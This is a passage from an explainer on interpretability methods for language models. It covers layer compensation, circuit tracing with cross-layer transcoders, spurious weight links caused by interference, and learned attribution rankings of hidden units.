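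Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the second layer was responding to the first by scaling the first layer's vector up or down before the second layer received it. The opposition grew and shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the vector, the second layer sometimes added something in the missing direction instead. This resembles the compensation that McGrath and colleagues observed, but it may have a different cause, since removing the vector puts the model in an unusual state.

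The second layer cancelled some of what the first had added and strengthened other parts. Patrawala and colleagues used a linear approximation of the second layer to examine the fifty directions that accounted for the largest shares of the first layer's vector. Many of these directions were either almost completely cancelled or strengthened by about half. Together, the fifty directions accounted for only a little over 15% of the variance, so they give an incomplete picture of what happens to the vector.

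A hidden unit that writes mainly in a cancelled direction could have a large direct contribution that the next layer removes. We don't know how often this happens, because Patrawala and colleagues compared the vectors, not their effects on the logits. Some of what the next layer removes may lie in directions to which the final matrix gives little weight.

### Circuit tracing

One way to deal with these responses is to calculate contributions between units as well as to the logits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, takes this approach and, for a given text, draws a graph of the steps that lead to the model's next word.

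They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. They used this network's units, called features, instead of the model's own hidden units, because one hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things. The transcoder for an 18-layer model has up to 10 million features, but only about a hundred are active for any token, and many have a recognisable meaning.

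The link from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the first feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them. This is the contribution formula again, with another feature in place of the output. The weight adds up all the direct routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. To make these routes linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The links into a feature then add up to its net input, just as Sanger's contributions add up to an output's.

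In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for their first letters, which then supported a feature for producing "DAG". Direct logit attribution would not show these steps because it covers only the final contributions to the logits.

"National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing the model's attention patterns, an effect the graph can't show because those patterns are fixed. Fixing the divisors similarly hides the main effect of an entropy neuron.

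The replacement network is also only an approximation. When the largest set of features replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the network's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test texts, all of which the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. For each text they study, Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but the original model may still compute those outputs differently. They therefore changed features inside the original model and compared the results with the graph. The results generally agreed in direction and kind, with some exceptions.

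### Why weights alone produce spurious links

A weight between two features applies to every text, so a map of the weights alone might describe the whole model. Ameisen and colleagues tried this but found the weights were often harder to interpret than the graphs because of interference.

Interference arises because a model seems to represent more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. Three evenly spaced directions are 120° apart, so unit vectors along any two of them have a dot product of −0.5. If features read and wrote along these directions, they would have sizeable weights between them even if they were unrelated.

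Such a weight has no effect unless the first feature is active. Multiplying by the activation removes the link whenever the first feature is inactive, and the graph also leaves out later features that are inactive. Together these steps remove nearly all possible links, since ten million features form tens of trillions of pairs but only about a hundred features are active for a token.

This argument for the product is more practical than the one about rescaling hidden units, because interference occurs in networks as they are. But the argument rests partly on how easily people can interpret the links. A weight that looks spurious on familiar texts could matter on a text that activates both features. Weights alone can also be useful in a narrow task, as when Ameisen and colleagues used them to study how a model adds small numbers.

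Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library that draws these graphs for popular models with downloadable weights.

### Do learned features do better than hidden units?

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation, and Ameisen and colleagues note that hidden units can give useful graphs without one. Arora and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. As described earlier, about 200 hidden units were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

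Reproducing the preference took about 100 times as many numbers from the MLPs' output vectors as hidden units. This may be because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages individual units to have distinct roles. Reproducing it with features learned by sparse autoencoders took about as many features as hidden units, so training the autoencoders brought little advantage on this task.

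Selecting connections was harder. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring hidden units, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve over 80% of the preference. Scoring connections by direct effect worked better than scoring them by total effect. This makes sense, since a total effect includes influence that passes through other units and belongs to their connections too.

They then studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Their method selected 257 hidden units for this question. The researchers read automatically generated descriptions of these units, picked out 23, and sorted them into six groups with roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

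Multiplying the activations in each group by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of the 50 questions, changing a single "say a capital" unit could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

These experiments show that the selected units can control the answer. They are weaker evidence that the 23 units carry out the whole calculation, because the researchers chose the units by hand and set a separate factor between −4 and 4 for each group. The scores used to select the 257 units also measured contributions to the sum of the five highest logits instead of a difference between logits, so a unit like E, which raises every logit equally, could score highly without affecting the answer. The steering experiments avoid this problem because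 they measure changes in the model's answers.

Researchers still use the simple product of activation and gradient to attribute language models' outputs to hidden units. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), for example, uses it to estimate how much the probability of an answer would fall if a hidden unit were set to zero.

### Learning the ranking

A newer approach trains the ranking of units directly. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, give every unit a score, which starts at zero. Each training step has four parts:

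1. Choose at random how many units to keep.
2. Use the scores to decide how much of each unit's activation to keep, and replace the rest with its activation on a contrasting input.
3. Measure how well the model still gives its original answer.
4. Adjust the scores to improve that result.

The first adjustment follows the difference in a unit's activation between the two inputs, multiplied by a gradient. The learned ranking therefore starts as a centred version of activation times gradient, and testing many combinations of units then improves it.

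On the benchmark described earlier, which tests connections between larger components, this method scored 5.6 on the main measure and the next best entry scored 1.95. The method also scored highest on that measure when used to rank individual hidden units in Llama 3.1 8B.

A higher score on that measure doesn't necessarily mean a closer match to the model. The score averages the share of the model's logit difference that survives as the selection grows. A selection that reproduced the difference exactly at every size would score about 1. Scores can go much higher because a selection may leave out parts that reduce the difference, making it larger than in the intact model. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected parts strongly support the answer rather than faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour.

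Arora, Acharya and colleagues added a second measure to address this. It counts how often the selected parts favor the right answer, and gives more weight to small selections. On this measure, the learned ranking beat integrated gradients for some types of component and was slightly behind for others. Training it more often on small selections put it ahead of integrated gradients but lowered its score on the first measure.

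They also compared rankings of whole attention heads and whole MLPs. The gradient methods that performed poorly produced rankings that largely matched the learned ranking for attention heads but not for MLPs, which contain the hidden units.
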